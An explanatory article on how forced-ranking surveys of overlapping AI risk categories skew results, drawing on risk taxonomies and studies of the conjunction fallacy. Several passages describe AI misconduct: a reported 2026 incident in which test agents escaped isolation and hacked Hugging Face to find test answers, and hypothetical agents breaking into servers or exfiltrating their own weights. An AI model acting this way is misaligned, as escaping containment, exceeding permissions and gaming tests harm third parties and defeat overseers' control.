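# Forced rankings of overlapping AI risks in expert surveys

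## How surveys rank AI risks, and what it means for categories to overlap

Researchers often ask experts which risks of artificial intelligence (AI) deserve the most attention. They draw up a list of risks and send it to people who build AI systems, study them or work on rules for them. Each expert ranks the list, picks a few items, or scores every item on a scale. The researchers then combine the answers, usually into a table with the greatest risk at the top. The method suits this subject because many of the feared events have not happened yet, so nobody can count them. Its weakness is that the listed risks often overlap, so a single event can belong under several of them.

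Suppose the list has only three items: systems failure, AI-enabled cyberattack and misalignment. Systems failure means harm caused when an AI system, or something that depends on it, stops working as it should. An AI-enabled cyberattack is an attack on computer systems that AI carries out or helps carry out. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. A respondent must rank the three by seriousness, without ties.

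She thinks of a hospital that uses an AI agent, a program that takes many steps on its own, to keep its patient records loading quickly. The agent needs more computing power, breaks into another company's servers to get it, and corrupts a network that both organisations share. The hospital's records go offline for two days and patients are harmed. Nobody wanted the agent to break into servers, so this is misalignment. The break-in is also a cyberattack, and the loss of the records is a systems failure. If this is what worries her most, all three survey items describe it, yet she must rank one of them first and another last. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) describes a similar break-in that has already happened, in which an AI system trained to probe for digital weaknesses escaped human control and hacked another company on its own.

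### Four ways to ask, and the number each one yields

A forced ranking makes the respondent put every listed item in order, without ties, with 1 for the top item, 2 for the next and so on. Surveys often combine the answers by averaging each item's positions to get its mean rank. If five of ten respondents rank cyberattack first, three rank it second and two rank it third, its mean rank is (5 × 1 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 3) / 10 = 1.7. On a list of three items, each respondent's positions add up to 6, so the three mean ranks also add up to 6, and one item can rise only if another falls. Positions also don't show how far apart the items are. Someone who thinks misalignment is a hundred times worse than systems failure may give the same order as someone who thinks it is only slightly worse.

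A top-three question asks respondents to choose three items from a longer list, either ranked or unranked. Results usually show the share of respondents who chose each item. For example, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 26.8 percent of experts put weapons and cyberattacks among their top three concerns. If everyone uses all three choices, the shares add up to 300 percent, so one item can again gain support only if others lose it. The question doesn't record a respondent's fourth choice, even if it nearly made the top three.

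In an independent rating, the respondent instead scores each item on a common scale, say from 1 for negligible to 5 for catastrophic, and the researcher reports each item's average. One item's score doesn't limit another's, so the respondent with the hospital in mind can give all three items a 5.

In a pairwise comparison, the respondent sees two items at a time and chooses the greater risk. The result is the share of answers that favour one item over the other, such as 60 percent for misalignment over systems failure. Encyclopedia.com's entry *ranking* calls this the most common method of ranking, but long lists require patience. A list of *n* items contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so three items make 3 pairs and ten items make 45.

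The reason to force an order is that many respondents use the freedom of ratings to avoid thinking. Pasek and Krosnick (2009), in *Optimizing Survey Questionnaire Design in Political Science*, cite a study with thirteen rating scales in which 42 percent of respondents gave nine or more of the objects the same score. They attribute this to respondents saving effort, and conclude that researchers who want an order should ask for one. Ranking takes longer, but on the evidence they review it gives more reliable and more valid answers. Anyone who wants to drop forced rankings has to answer that argument. One of Pasek and Krosnick's examples, though, is a ranking of candidates, who are separate people and don't overlap as AI risks can.

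### Exclusive categories, exhaustive categories and partitions

Two categories are mutually exclusive if nothing can belong to both. *Constructing Surveys* (Kelemen, Jhangiani and colleagues, 2023) uses religion as an example. Protestant and Catholic are mutually exclusive, but Christian and Catholic overlap because every Catholic is also a Christian. A set of categories is exhaustive if it covers every possible answer. Protestant and Catholic are not exhaustive, because a respondent may be Jewish, Hindu or Buddhist. A set with both properties is a partition, meaning every case falls into exactly one category.

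Survey guides advise against overlapping options when respondents may choose only one. St. Olaf College gives the example of age brackets of 25 to 30 and 30 to 35, where a 30-year-old could correctly tick either. The totals for both brackets are then off by an unknown amount, because the answers don't show how many 30-year-olds chose each one. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* also advises that options be exhaustive and not overlap. When several categories fit one person, Kelemen and colleagues would let the respondent tick all that apply. Pew generally avoids such lists because its 2019 study found that forced-choice questions tend to produce more accurate answers.

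The rule can still apply to a forced ranking, even though the ranking has room for every item. Some rankings of overlapping things are sound because people agree on what to count and how to treat the overlap. Anyone can order Asia, Europe and France by population, for example, because everyone understands that the French count towards Europe too. A list of AI risks may come with neither agreement. The respondent with the hospital in mind then has the same problem as the 30-year-old, because three items have an equal claim to first place and only one can take it.

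Researchers also cannot assume that people treat a broad item as the sum of everything under it. In January 2002, Pew Research Center asked half of a sample whether President Bush should concentrate on domestic policy or foreign policy, and 52 percent chose domestic policy while 34 percent chose foreign policy. When Pew replaced "foreign policy" with one part of it, "the war on terrorism", 52 percent chose the war on terrorism and 33 percent chose domestic policy. Logically, a person who cares most about the war on terrorism should also prefer the broader category that contains it. Four months after the September 11 attacks, the narrower phrase probably brought something to mind that the broader one did not.

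### An early example: misuse, failures and structural risk

This difficulty appeared in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022), which surveyed AI practitioners, academics and risk analysts to gather material for scenarios of the future. The survey split the future of AI into 14 dimensions, such as the speed of progress and the strength of international rules, and listed 47 possible conditions under them. It collected 79 sets of answers on how likely each condition was and 42 on how much impact it would have. Some respondents reported only a basic knowledge of AI safety or governance.

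One of the 14 dimensions was the dominant class of risk, with three conditions to assess: misuse, failures and structural risk. Misuse covered cyberattacks and disinformation. Structural risk meant gradual changes in how society works as AI takes over more decisions, including a greater chance of military escalation.

The survey by Kilian and colleagues mixed ranking with rating. They describe their questions as asking participants to "judge or rank" each condition. In a version of the online form for the impact questions, participants were told to rank misuse, accidents and structural risk from most to least, but were given the same five answers for each, from a great increase in stability, safety or security to a great decrease, as on a rating scale. The published results are also ratings, given as average scores between 0 and 1, although the paper often uses the word "ranked". Misuse scored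 0.71 for impact and 0.62 for likelihood, failures 0.68 and 0.74, and structural risk 0.58 and 0.61. Misuse came first for impact, though the margin is too small to mean much with 42 answers, and failures came first more clearly for likelihood.

Some participants objected that the dimensions were not all mutually exclusive. Kilian and colleagues responded by telling people to assess each condition independently, which makes sense for a rating but is awkward for a ranking. The effect is visible in the likelihood scores, which the paper treats as percentages and which add up to 197 for the three classes of risk. If only one class can be dominant, the probabilities cannot add up to more than 100. Either respondents did not see the three classes as mutually exclusive, or they used the scale more loosely than as a measure of probability.

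The survey's definitions would not have removed the overlap between categories. The definition of misuse begins with the condition that "Alignment is under control", which excludes misaligned systems. A respondent who pictured the hospital's rogue agent therefore could not have classed it as misuse, even though a cyberattack is central to the story. The definition of failures covers both breakdowns in sensitive infrastructure and misaligned goals, so it merges two items from the list of systems failure, cyberattack and misalignment. It also begins with AI systems gaining more control over decisions, which is close to the core of structural risk. Goal alignment also appears as a condition under another dimension, with a likelihood score of 0.74, the same as failures.

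### One hundred imagined incidents

To illustrate the overlap, suppose a respondent pictures 100 serious AI incidents and notes which of the three labels fit each one. The numbers below are made up and are not a forecast.

| Systems failure | AI-enabled cyberattack | Misalignment | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | no | 20 |
| no | yes | no | 22 |
| no | no | yes | 6 |
| yes | yes | no | 14 |
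| yes | no | yes | 16 |
| no | yes | yes | 8 |
| yes | yes | yes | 14 |
| | | **Total** | **100** |

The row with 16 incidents holds cases that are both systems failures and misalignment but involve no cyberattack. For example, a water company might give an AI system the job of cutting its energy bill. The system learns to save energy by running the pumps below a safe pressure, which nobody at the company wanted, until the supply to a whole district stops. This is misalignment because the system pursued an aim its users did not intend, and it is a systems failure because the water supply stopped working.

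Each incident is in exactly one of the seven rows, so the rows form a partition and add up to 100. The three labels at the top of the table are exhaustive, since they cover every incident, but they overlap and so are not a partition. Only 48 incidents carry a single label, while 38 carry two and 14 carry all three. A respondent who has to rank the labels must decide how to treat the 52 incidents with more than one label, and different decisions can put different labels on top. She may also think some incidents are far worse than others, which the table does not reflect because it counts each incident once.

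Ranking the rows instead of the labels would remove the overlap, but it can give respondents many more items to rank. Each row is a combination of labels, and *n* labels have 2ⁿ − 1 possible combinations because an incident must have at least one label. Three labels make 7 rows, which a patient respondent could rank, but ten labels make 1,023.

### What people do with the order

A distorted ranking can lead to the wrong priorities, because people use rankings to decide what to do first. Konisky notes in *Comparative Risk Projects* that public agencies at all levels of government have ranked environmental problems to help set their priorities. *Comparative risk and public policy* describes the usual sequence, in which participants first rank the problems by the risk they pose, then set priorities for action with scarce resources in mind.

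The people who write a survey's list of risks can influence the ranking before anyone answers. Morgan, Florig and colleagues (2000) point out in *Categorizing Risks for Risk Ranking* that any practical ranking must group hazards into a manageable number of categories. They add that defining the categories requires value choices, which can have important implications for the ranking.

Surveys of AI risk can also influence people through headlines, which have room for only the top item or two. Someone who reads that experts rank cyberattacks as the greatest AI risk doesn't learn where the survey drew the line between cyberattacks and the next risk. Missing that distinction can do more harm when it affects budgets. If misalignment came last of the three, a funder might cut research on it, thinking it a small and separate problem. Misalignment alone accounts for 6 of the hundred incidents in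 the table, but it also plays a part in 38 of the others.

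## Why lists of AI risks overlap

Lists of AI risks overlap mainly because their items describe different aspects of the same risk. One fire, for example, can be arson, a petrol fire, a warehouse fire and a fire that spread because nobody had serviced the sprinklers. These descriptions are compatible because they concern who started the fire, what fed it, where it broke out and why it grew. A survey could require fire officers to rank these four categories by seriousness, but it would be hard to say what the order measured.

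Most items on AI risk lists answer one of five questions: who intended harm, what went wrong inside the AI system, how the harm was done, what broke or was damaged, and what background condition made the harm more likely. "Misalignment" describes a problem with the system's aims, "AI-enabled cyberattack" describes how the harm was done, and "systems failure" describes what broke. A single incident can fit all three labels, as when a misaligned AI agent disables a hospital's computers through a cyberattack.

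### How the MIT repository came to have two taxonomies

Researchers usually mix questions by accident, when they try to cover the whole subject by combining lists that other people drew up for other purposes. The AI Risk Repository, a public database led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is a large example. In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) describe 1,725 risks taken from 74 existing taxonomies and frameworks. They found that people use the same word for different problems and different words for the same problem.

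An earlier version of *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) explains how the team sorted the 1,612 risks it had then collected from 65 documents. The team recorded each risk as its source presented it, picked the existing scheme that fitted best, and revised that scheme until every risk had a place. A single scheme was not enough because some documents sorted risks by broad causes, such as "Diffusion of responsibility", and others by narrower hazards, such as "Noisy Training Data". The team could not translate one kind of category into the other, so it built two taxonomies and placed the risks in both.

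The causal taxonomy classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI system caused it, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after the system went into use. Each classification also has an "other" option for unclear cases, so every risk fits exactly one option. In the earlier version, 39 percent of the risks came from human decisions or actions, 41 percent came from AI systems, and 20 percent were "other". On intent, 34 percent were intentional, 35 percent were unintentional, and 31 percent were "other". Almost a third of the descriptions therefore left open whether anyone or anything intended the harm, and a survey respondent who reads a similar description has to decide that for herself.

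The domain taxonomy, which *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* presented to its experts, sorts the same risks into 7 domains and 24 subdomains. Its domains mix the five questions. "Malicious actors & misuse" is about who meant harm, while "AI system safety, failures, & limitations" is mostly about what went wrong inside the system. "Socioeconomic & environmental" includes damage, such as rising inequality, as well as background conditions, such as weak regulation.

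The documents that Slattery and colleagues reviewed mentioned 8 of the 24 subdomains on average, and none mentioned all 24, so a survey that borrowed its list from a typical document would leave out about two thirds of them. Merging the lists fills these gaps, which is a good reason to do it, but it also puts items side by side that their original authors never meant anyone to compare.

The repository handles overlap with a coding rule. According to a footnote in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the coders put each risk into its single most relevant domain, without treating the domains as mutually exclusive. This prevents double counting, but a risk can still fit other domains. The rule works for a database, where trained coders sort written descriptions one at a time. Survey respondents, however, see the domain names and have to imagine the risks in each. The study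 lists overlap among its limitations, noting that some risks, such as disinformation and the erosion of trust in institutions, overlap or interact but that "our taxonomy forced distinct labels".

### Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics

Two of the 24 subdomains are especially hard to tell apart. "Weapons & cyberattacks" covers using AI to develop cyber weapons, develop or improve other weapons, or cause mass harm with them. "Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems with abilities, such as cyber-offence and weapons development, that could help cause mass harm.

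*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* offers a test for telling "weapons and cyberattacks" apart from "dangerous capabilities". A harm belongs in the first category if it requires a human to wield AI as a weapon, and in the second if it could come about through misuse, misalignment or accident alike. Suppose a criminal gang uses an AI system to write malware that shuts down a port. People wielded the AI as a weapon, which points to the first category, but a misaligned system with the same skill could have shut down the port on its own, which points to the second. The answer depends on whether the respondent thinks about this particular attack or about port shutdowns in general. According to the study, an AI system helping to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both categories. The two definitions that the experts read also don't include the test.

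The overlap goes beyond this pair. A capability causes harm only when something puts it to use, and the definition of dangerous capabilities lists three possible causes: malicious people, misaligned AI systems, or a failure in the AI system. These resemble the three items in the hospital example, so this one subdomain overlaps with all of them. The definition of the misalignment subdomain in turn describes misaligned systems using dangerous capabilities to seek power or reach other goals.

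"Competitive dynamics", a race in which companies or states develop and release AI quickly to gain an advantage, overlaps with other items for a different reason. The race makes companies and states more likely to release unsafe systems, and much of its harm comes through other risks on the list. Suppose the company that sold the hospital its agent had skipped a month of testing to launch before a rival. There would still be one incident, but it would now fit a fourth label. "Governance failure", meaning regulation that doesn't keep up with AI, overlaps with other items in much the same way.

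An expert may reasonably rank competitive dynamics first because she believes that slowing the AI race would reduce accidents, misuse and misalignment together. She is judging where to intervene, while a colleague who ranks cyberattacks first may be judging which events would do the most damage. Competitive dynamics ranked among the five most severe risks in the MIT study, but the ranking alone doesn't show which of these judgments the experts were making.

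### Two schemes that start from how harm arises

A shorter list can come closer to sorting risks by a single question. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into three groups. Malicious use, which the report also calls misuse, is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm. Malfunctions occur when an AI system fails or behaves in unexpected and harmful ways. Systemic risks come from the widespread use of AI across society and the economy.

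These groups mostly sort risks by how harm comes about, but some topics within them are defined in other ways. Cyberattacks, a means of causing harm, appear under malicious use. Loss of control appears under malfunctions, and effects on jobs, a kind of damage, appear under systemic risks. Manipulation is listed under malicious use, although Bengio and colleagues also describe chatbots that foster dependence without anyone intending it, and AI systems that might manipulate people to escape oversight. They state that the three groups are "not exhaustive or mutually exclusive" and that a risk may cut across several.

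The same term can mean different things in different documents, which can mislead readers. Bengio and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently from their report, to mean risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models. A large enough cyberattack could be a systemic risk under the Act's definition, but their report places cyberattacks under malicious use.

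The AI company Google DeepMind takes a stricter approach. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, wanted to group risks that call for similar countermeasures, so they sorted them by features such as which actor, if any, has bad intent. They deliberately avoided subject areas such as cyber-offence. Their scheme has four parts:

- Misuse means that a user instructs an AI system to cause harm against the developer's wishes.
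- Misalignment means that the AI system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend.
- Mistakes are harms that the AI system causes without knowing it.
- Structural risks arise from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, where no single one is at fault.

An example from the paper shows that a systems failure can come from either a mistake or misalignment. An AI agent running a power grid doesn't know that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line and causes an outage by mistake. If the agent had known what would happen and overloaded the line anyway, against its developer's wishes, the same outage would be misalignment. Residents would see the same systems failure either way, but the developer would need different remedies. Testing and safety checks help against mistakes, while misalignment also calls for methods that work against a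 system acting as an adversary.

Shah and colleagues use the word "knowingly" broadly. They count harm as misalignment if its source lies in the AI system or its training, even when the system couldn't put the reason into words. They include a loan system that rejects minority applicants because of a bias in the model. The MIT repository has separate subdomains for unfair discrimination and for AI pursuing its own goals, so someone using it to classify risks would probably put the same loan system under discrimination.

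Risks can overlap even when a list sorts them by a single question, because several actors can contribute to the same event. Shah and colleagues give an example that involves both misalignment and misuse, in which a misaligned AI system recruits a malicious person to help smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. They write that "this is not a categorization", since their four risk areas are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive, and they recommend combining the countermeasures for each area involved. Developers can easily do this, but a forced ranking doesn't let respondents combine areas.

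### One incident under several labels

The break-in that ABC News reported as the work of rogue AI models shows how these categories apply to a real event. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, with some of their usual safeguards reduced. AI agents running on the models got out of the isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* dates the intrusion to around 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

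Descriptions of the incident use different labels. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) filed the event under security and called it "an unprecedented cyber incident". Five weeks later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), uses two labels in one sentence, saying that a malfunction led to a cyberattack. An AI system wrote the entry, which doesn't represent the OECD's official view.

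The labels are compatible once each one is matched to its question.

| Question | Answer for the July 2026 incident | Label it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Who meant harm? | No person directed the attack on Hugging Face | None, and it counts against misuse |
| What went wrong inside the AI system? | The agents sought test answers in ways OpenAI did not intend | Misalignment |
| By what means did the harm come about? | The agents broke into another company's computers | AI-enabled cyberattack |
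| What broke or suffered damage? | The test's isolation failed, and the agents obtained some private data | Systems failure |
| What made the harm likelier? | The models were skilled at hacking and had reduced safeguards | Dangerous capabilities |

Systems failure is the most debatable of these labels because the agents were very good at what they did, but their isolation was supposed to hold and didn't. Joshua Saxe, a security entrepreneur who used to work at Meta, took a similar view when he told Scientific American that models had become powerful enough for failures in testing to spill into real systems. OpenAI also reports a more ordinary breakdown on 4 July, a week before the main intrusion at Hugging Face, when heavy activity by its agents knocked out one of its internal services.

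The Astral Codex Ten post *The Hugging Face Incident* reports that some experts suggested OpenAI had botched its test environment, and argues that treating the event as anything other than a misaligned AI going rogue misses the point. The environment had a gap and the agents used it. Both sides could accept these facts, but they disagree about which matters more. A survey respondent thinking of this incident would have to decide that before ranking systems failure against misalignment.

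The three schemes also classify the incident differently. Under the MIT repository's rule, a coder would probably choose the subdomain for AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human ones. She could also justify choosing dangerous capabilities, or "multi-agent risks", because the agents worked together. The weapons and cyberattacks subdomain, which many people would try first, fails the footnote's test because nobody used the agents as a weapon against Hugging Face.

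In the scheme used by Bengio and colleagues, the incident is a malfunction, but it doesn't fit well under either of the two malfunction topics. Reliability challenges are mainly about errors such as false information and flawed code. Loss of control means there is no clear path to regaining control, but Hugging Face stopped the intrusion. Bengio and colleagues discuss cyberattacks under deliberate human misuse.

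The DeepMind scheme gives the clearest answer, misalignment, because the agents acted against the developer's intent and one agent's reasoning described the intrusion as "arguably unauthorized". But the scheme has no obvious place for human error in setting up the test, since its category of mistakes covers only those made by AI systems.

### Choosing categories for a purpose

The DeepMind grouping helps a developer decide whether to defend against a hostile user or a hostile model. It would suit a national cybersecurity agency less well. The agency has to protect networks from break-ins whoever or whatever carries them out, but the grouping puts some attacks under misuse and others, including the one on Hugging Face, under misalignment. An insurer might prefer to group incidents by the damage they cause, since that determines what it has to pay.

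Risk researchers had to choose how to group risks long before there were surveys of AI risk. Morgan and colleagues advise most organisations that manage risks to start by grouping them in one of two ways. The first is by initiating event, which is whatever starts the chain that leads to harm, such as a pipe bursting at a chemical plant. The second is by environmental loading, which is what enters the environment, such as the amount of a pollutant that a factory releases. Morgan and colleagues expect that organisations will then have to modify these categories in light of other considerations, and recommend that they consider several ways of grouping the risks and draw on elements of each.

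A list of AI risks can be based on initiating events more easily than on pollutants. It might have separate categories for harms that start with a person's malicious instruction, an AI system's unintended aim, and a technical fault. The attack on the port would go under malicious instruction, and the water company's pumps under unintended aim. The July incident would be harder to place, because people could disagree about whether it began with the agents' aims or with the gap in the test environment. "Cyberattack" would disappear from the list because it describes a means, and readers could no longer find out how much experts worry about cyberattacks. Morgan and colleagues warn about this kind of value choice.

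They suggest that running several rankings of the same risks with different categories could be useful in principle. They doubt that government agencies would have the resources or patience, but think that other groups might. For AI, part of the preparation is already done, because the MIT repository records both a cause and a domain for its risks. A research team could ask some experts to rank the risks grouped by who or what causes them, and others to rank them grouped by domain. If misalignment came near the top in one ranking and near the bottom in the other, the team would have reason to suspect that the categories caused the difference before concluding that the experts disagreed about the danger.

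## What respondents may take an overlapping category to mean

A respondent has at least four sensible ways to decide which of the hundred imagined incidents count towards systems failure, AI-enabled cyberattack and misalignment, and she may choose one without noticing. Depending on which she chooses, three different risks can rank first, even though her beliefs about the incidents stay the same.

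### Four readings of one list

On an inclusive reading, a category covers every event that has the feature, including events that also fit other categories. The incident in which the water company's AI system ran the pumps below a safe pressure counts towards both systems failure and misalignment. A respondent who reads the list this way adds up every row of the table with a "yes" under the label. Systems failure gets 20 + 14 + 16 + 14 = 64 incidents, cyberattack gets 22 + 14 + 8 + 14 = 58, and misalignment gets 6 + 16 + 8 + 14 = 44. The three counts add up to 166 because she counts 38 incidents twice and 14 three times.

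On an exclusive reading, a category covers only events that fit no other item on the list. People often use words this way. If a menu offers "salad" and "chicken salad", someone who orders the salad expects it to come without chicken. Similarly, a respondent who sees "cyberattack" next to "misalignment" may take it to mean an attack by human criminals whose software does exactly what they want. On this reading, cyberattack comes first with 22 incidents, followed by systems failure with 20 and misalignment with 6. The other 52 incidents drop out of the comparison.

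Under a root-cause reading, a respondent assigns each event to the category that started it. Suppose the respondent treats misalignment as the origin wherever it is present, and cyberattack as the origin of any other incident that involves one. Misalignment then gets 44 incidents, cyberattack gets 22 + 14 = 36, and systems failure gets the 20 that involve only systems failure. Someone who wants to prevent incidents might well think this way.

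Under a final-event reading, a respondent assigns each event to the category that names what finally did the damage. If systems failure is the end point in every incident that involves it, and cyberattack is the end point in the other incidents that involve one, then systems failure gets 64 incidents, cyberattack gets 22 + 8 = 30, and misalignment gets 6. This reading would come naturally to a hospital's emergency planner, who has to cope with lost records whatever caused the loss.

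| Reading | Systems failure | AI-enabled cyberattack | Misalignment | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusive | 64 | 58 | 44 | Systems failure |
| Exclusive | 20 | 22 | 6 | AI-enabled cyberattack |
| Root-cause | 20 | 36 | 44 | Misalignment |
| Final-event | 64 | 30 | 6 | Systems failure |

The inclusive and final-event readings produce the same order, so a researcher who sees only the ranking cannot tell which one respondents used. But the underlying beliefs about misalignment look very different, with 44 incidents under one reading and 6 under the other.

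The root-cause result depends heavily on the assumption that misalignment always comes first. The attack would come first if, for example, attackers tampered with the data that a company uses to train an AI system, so that the system later pursued aims the company never intended. The table has 22 incidents that involve both cyberattack and misalignment, and if the attack came first in only 5 of them, cyberattack would lead by 41 to 39. The final-event order is less sensitive to such assumptions. An attack could follow a systems failure, since a fault in a login system might let attackers copy patients' files. But 18 of the 28 incidents that involve both systems failure and cyberattack would have to end with the attack before cyberattack overtook systems failure.

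A respondent may also read some items inclusively and others exclusively. Someone who works on misalignment might count every incident that involves any misalignment, but only plain cases of cyberattack and systems failure. Her counts would be 44 for misalignment, 22 for cyberattack and 20 for systems failure. Reading each of the three items either way gives eight combinations, which produce five of the six possible orders. The missing order is misalignment, then systems failure, then cyberattack.

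### Likelihood, severity and other criteria

Respondents also have to decide what puts one risk above another. If they are told to rank risks by "seriousness" or name the "greatest" ones, they could judge by likelihood, severity if the event happens, or expected harm (likelihood multiplied by severity). They could also judge by neglect (how little anyone is doing about the risk) or by what worries them most. The choice can change the result even when the categories stay fixed. In the survey by Kilian and colleagues, misuse came first for impact, but failures came first for likelihood.

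The ranking depends on the criterion as well as the reading. Suppose that, among the hundred incidents, each one that involves misalignment does three units of harm and every other incident does one. On the inclusive reading, systems failure covers 34 incidents without misalignment and 30 with it, for a total harm of 34 + (30 × 3) = 124. Cyberattack comes to 36 + (22 × 3) = 102, and misalignment to 44 × 3 = 132. Misalignment therefore ranks first by total harm, although it ranks last by number of incidents on the same reading.

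| Reading | Most likely | Most severe on average | Most expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusive | Systems failure | Misalignment | Misalignment |
| Exclusive | AI-enabled cyberattack | Misalignment | AI-enabled cyberattack |
| Root-cause | Misalignment | Misalignment | Misalignment |
| Final-event | Systems failure | Misalignment | Systems failure |

Misalignment ranks first for severity under every reading only because the example assumes that it makes incidents worse. The top risk for expected harm still depends on the reading.

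Ranking risks by neglect or personal concern requires information that no table of incidents contains. An expert might rank systems failure last for neglect because companies lose customers when their products break, and so already have a reason to prevent it. Her personal concern may depend on her own field or on that week's news. With four readings and five criteria, respondents could interpret the same line of instructions as any of 20 different questions, or more if they mix readings.

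Some disagreement between experts may therefore come only from reading the categories differently. Suppose three experts accept the table of incidents and rank by likelihood, but one uses the exclusive reading, one the root-cause reading and one the final-event reading. Each puts a different risk first, and the researcher reports that the experts disagree. If she had asked them how many incidents they expected in each of the seven rows, they would have given the same answers.

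Matching answers can also be misleading. An expert who accepts the table and reads the items inclusively puts misalignment last, although she thinks it plays a part in 44 of the hundred incidents. A colleague who thinks misalignment almost never happens also puts it last. The two would probably disagree about how much money to spend on preventing it.

### The Linda problem

The best-known evidence that people do not rank overlapping items by how much each one covers comes from a puzzle about a fictional woman named Linda. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes her as 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a philosophy student, she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants ranked eight statements about her present life from most to least probable. One was that Linda is a bank teller,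 and another was that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement.

Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the longer statement cannot be more probable than the shorter one. Yet in Linda's case and a similar one about a man, Bill, 88 percent of answers ranked the combination as more probable than its less likely part. Training in statistics made little difference. Among doctoral students in decision science, 85 percent made the error about Linda, compared with 89 percent of undergraduates with no background in statistics.

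Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judged by resemblance. Linda sounds like a feminist and not much like a bank teller, so adding feminism makes the description fit her better. Critics suggested that when "feminist bank teller" is also on the list, people may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. Under this exclusive reading, people are right to rank "bank teller" lower.

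Tversky and Kahneman had considered this possibility. They first cut the list to the two overlapping statements and asked 142 students which was more probable, and 85 percent chose the feminist bank teller. They then had another 119 people score each statement from 1 to 9. Scoring two overlapping events is an ordinary task, so people had no reason to narrow the meaning of "bank teller". Even so, 82 percent gave the feminist bank teller the higher score. In a third version, the shorter statement described Linda as a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the feminist movement. Among the 75 people who scored this version, the share who rated the feminist statement higher fell to 57 percent.

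That fall may mean that some people had been using the exclusive reading, but Tversky and Kahneman suspected that the added words worked as a hint about Linda's character. A separate comparison supports their suspicion, because people who saw only the "whether or not" version scored it higher than others scored plain "bank teller", although the two mean the same thing.

Later researchers blocked the exclusive reading more neatly by listing it as a separate item. Respondents would see "bank teller", "bank teller and feminist" and "bank teller and not a feminist". Anyone who took the first to mean the third would have to suppose that the researcher had listed the same thing twice. Tentori, Bonini and Osherson (2004), in *The conjunction fallacy*, used this technique in experiments on how people understand such questions. According to a later review by Katya Tentori, *What Can the Conjunction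 Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?*, the error was less common than in the original studies but still prevalent.

Other critics argued that "probable" can mean plausible or easy to imagine in everyday speech, the same kind of ambiguity that "serious" has in a risk survey. Researchers tested this by having people bet on the statements, since anyone who wants to win should choose the more likely event. Bonini, Tentori and Osherson, in *A Different Conjunction Fallacy*, combined betting with safeguards against the exclusive reading and still saw frequent errors. Hertwig, Benz and Krauss (2008) instead blamed the word "and", which has several meanings in ordinary language. Tentori and Crupi (2011), in *On the conjunction fallacy and the meaning of and, yet again*, repeated the 2008 study's check on how people understood "and", and their results contradicted that study's.

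Tentori's review concludes that misreadings somewhat inflated the original error rates, but that the error can still affect more than half of judgments when the wording is careful and the scenario is suitable. If so, some respondents to a survey of overlapping AI risks may narrow a category because of the options listed beside it, while others may understand the category as the researcher meant it and still rank it by how well it fits a vivid story. For example, a misaligned AI that hacks a power grid makes a better story than "systems failure", even though the resulting blackout would be an example of both.

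The format of the question also matters. Marshall and Meins (2026), in *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, cite a study in which 70 percent of people made the error when they rated the likelihood of each statement from 0 to 100. They cite another in which only 22 percent made the error when they imagined 100 individuals who matched a description and estimated how many fitted each statement. The studies differed in other ways too, so format may not explain the whole gap. But asking about 100 cases makes the overlap easier to see, because anyone counting feminist bank tellers can tell that they are also bank tellers.

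### When a general question loses one of its parts

An experiment on life satisfaction shows more directly how the meaning of a broad category can narrow. Schwarz, Strack and Mai (1991), in *Assimilation and contrast effects in part-whole question sequences*, asked people how satisfied they were with their life as a whole and with their marriage. The general question includes the specific one. The researchers varied the order and introduction of the questions, then measured the correlation between the two answers. A correlation of 0 means that the answers have no straight-line relationship, and a correlation of 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly along a straight line.

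When the general question came first, the correlation was 0.32. When the marriage question came first, it rose to 0.67, presumably because people had their marriage in mind when they thought about their life. In a third version, the marriage question again came first, but respondents learned from an introduction that two questions would follow, one about marriage and one about life in general. The correlation dropped to 0.18. Respondents seem to have reasoned that they had just reported on their marriage, so the second question must be about everything else. Explicitly asking about life aside from marriage produced almost the same correlation, 0.20.

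Both this result and the critics' account of the Linda problem rest on the idea that people treat a questionnaire as a conversation. The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that listeners expect a speaker to be cooperative. *The Informative Functions of Research Procedures*, by Bless, Strack and Schwarz, applies this to research. Participants assume that questions are informative, relevant, true and unambiguous, and use those assumptions to work out what a question means. If you know a colleague is going to ask about your family and then about your wife, you answer the first question about your children and parents. Asking whether Linda is more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller is strange if the words alone settle the answer, so a cooperative listener looks for a meaning that makes the question worth asking.

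A forced ranking of AI risks strongly suggests to respondents that the items are separate things, because they appear together under one instruction and must be ordered without ties. Someone who sees "misalignment" and "systems failure" on the same page may conclude that "systems failure" means ordinary breakdowns, since misalignment is already listed. Taking away the neighbouring items removes some of this ambiguity, which is one argument for comparing only two risks at a time.

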